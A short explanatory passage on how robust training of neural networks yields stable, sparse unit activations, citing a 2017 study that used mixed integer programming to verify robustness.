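Training for robustness can also produce sparse boundaries even when sparsity isn't part of the training objective. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) examined networks from several robust training methods, which estimate the worst-case error in very different ways. In every network, a significant fraction of the units provably kept the same state under any allowed change to the input.
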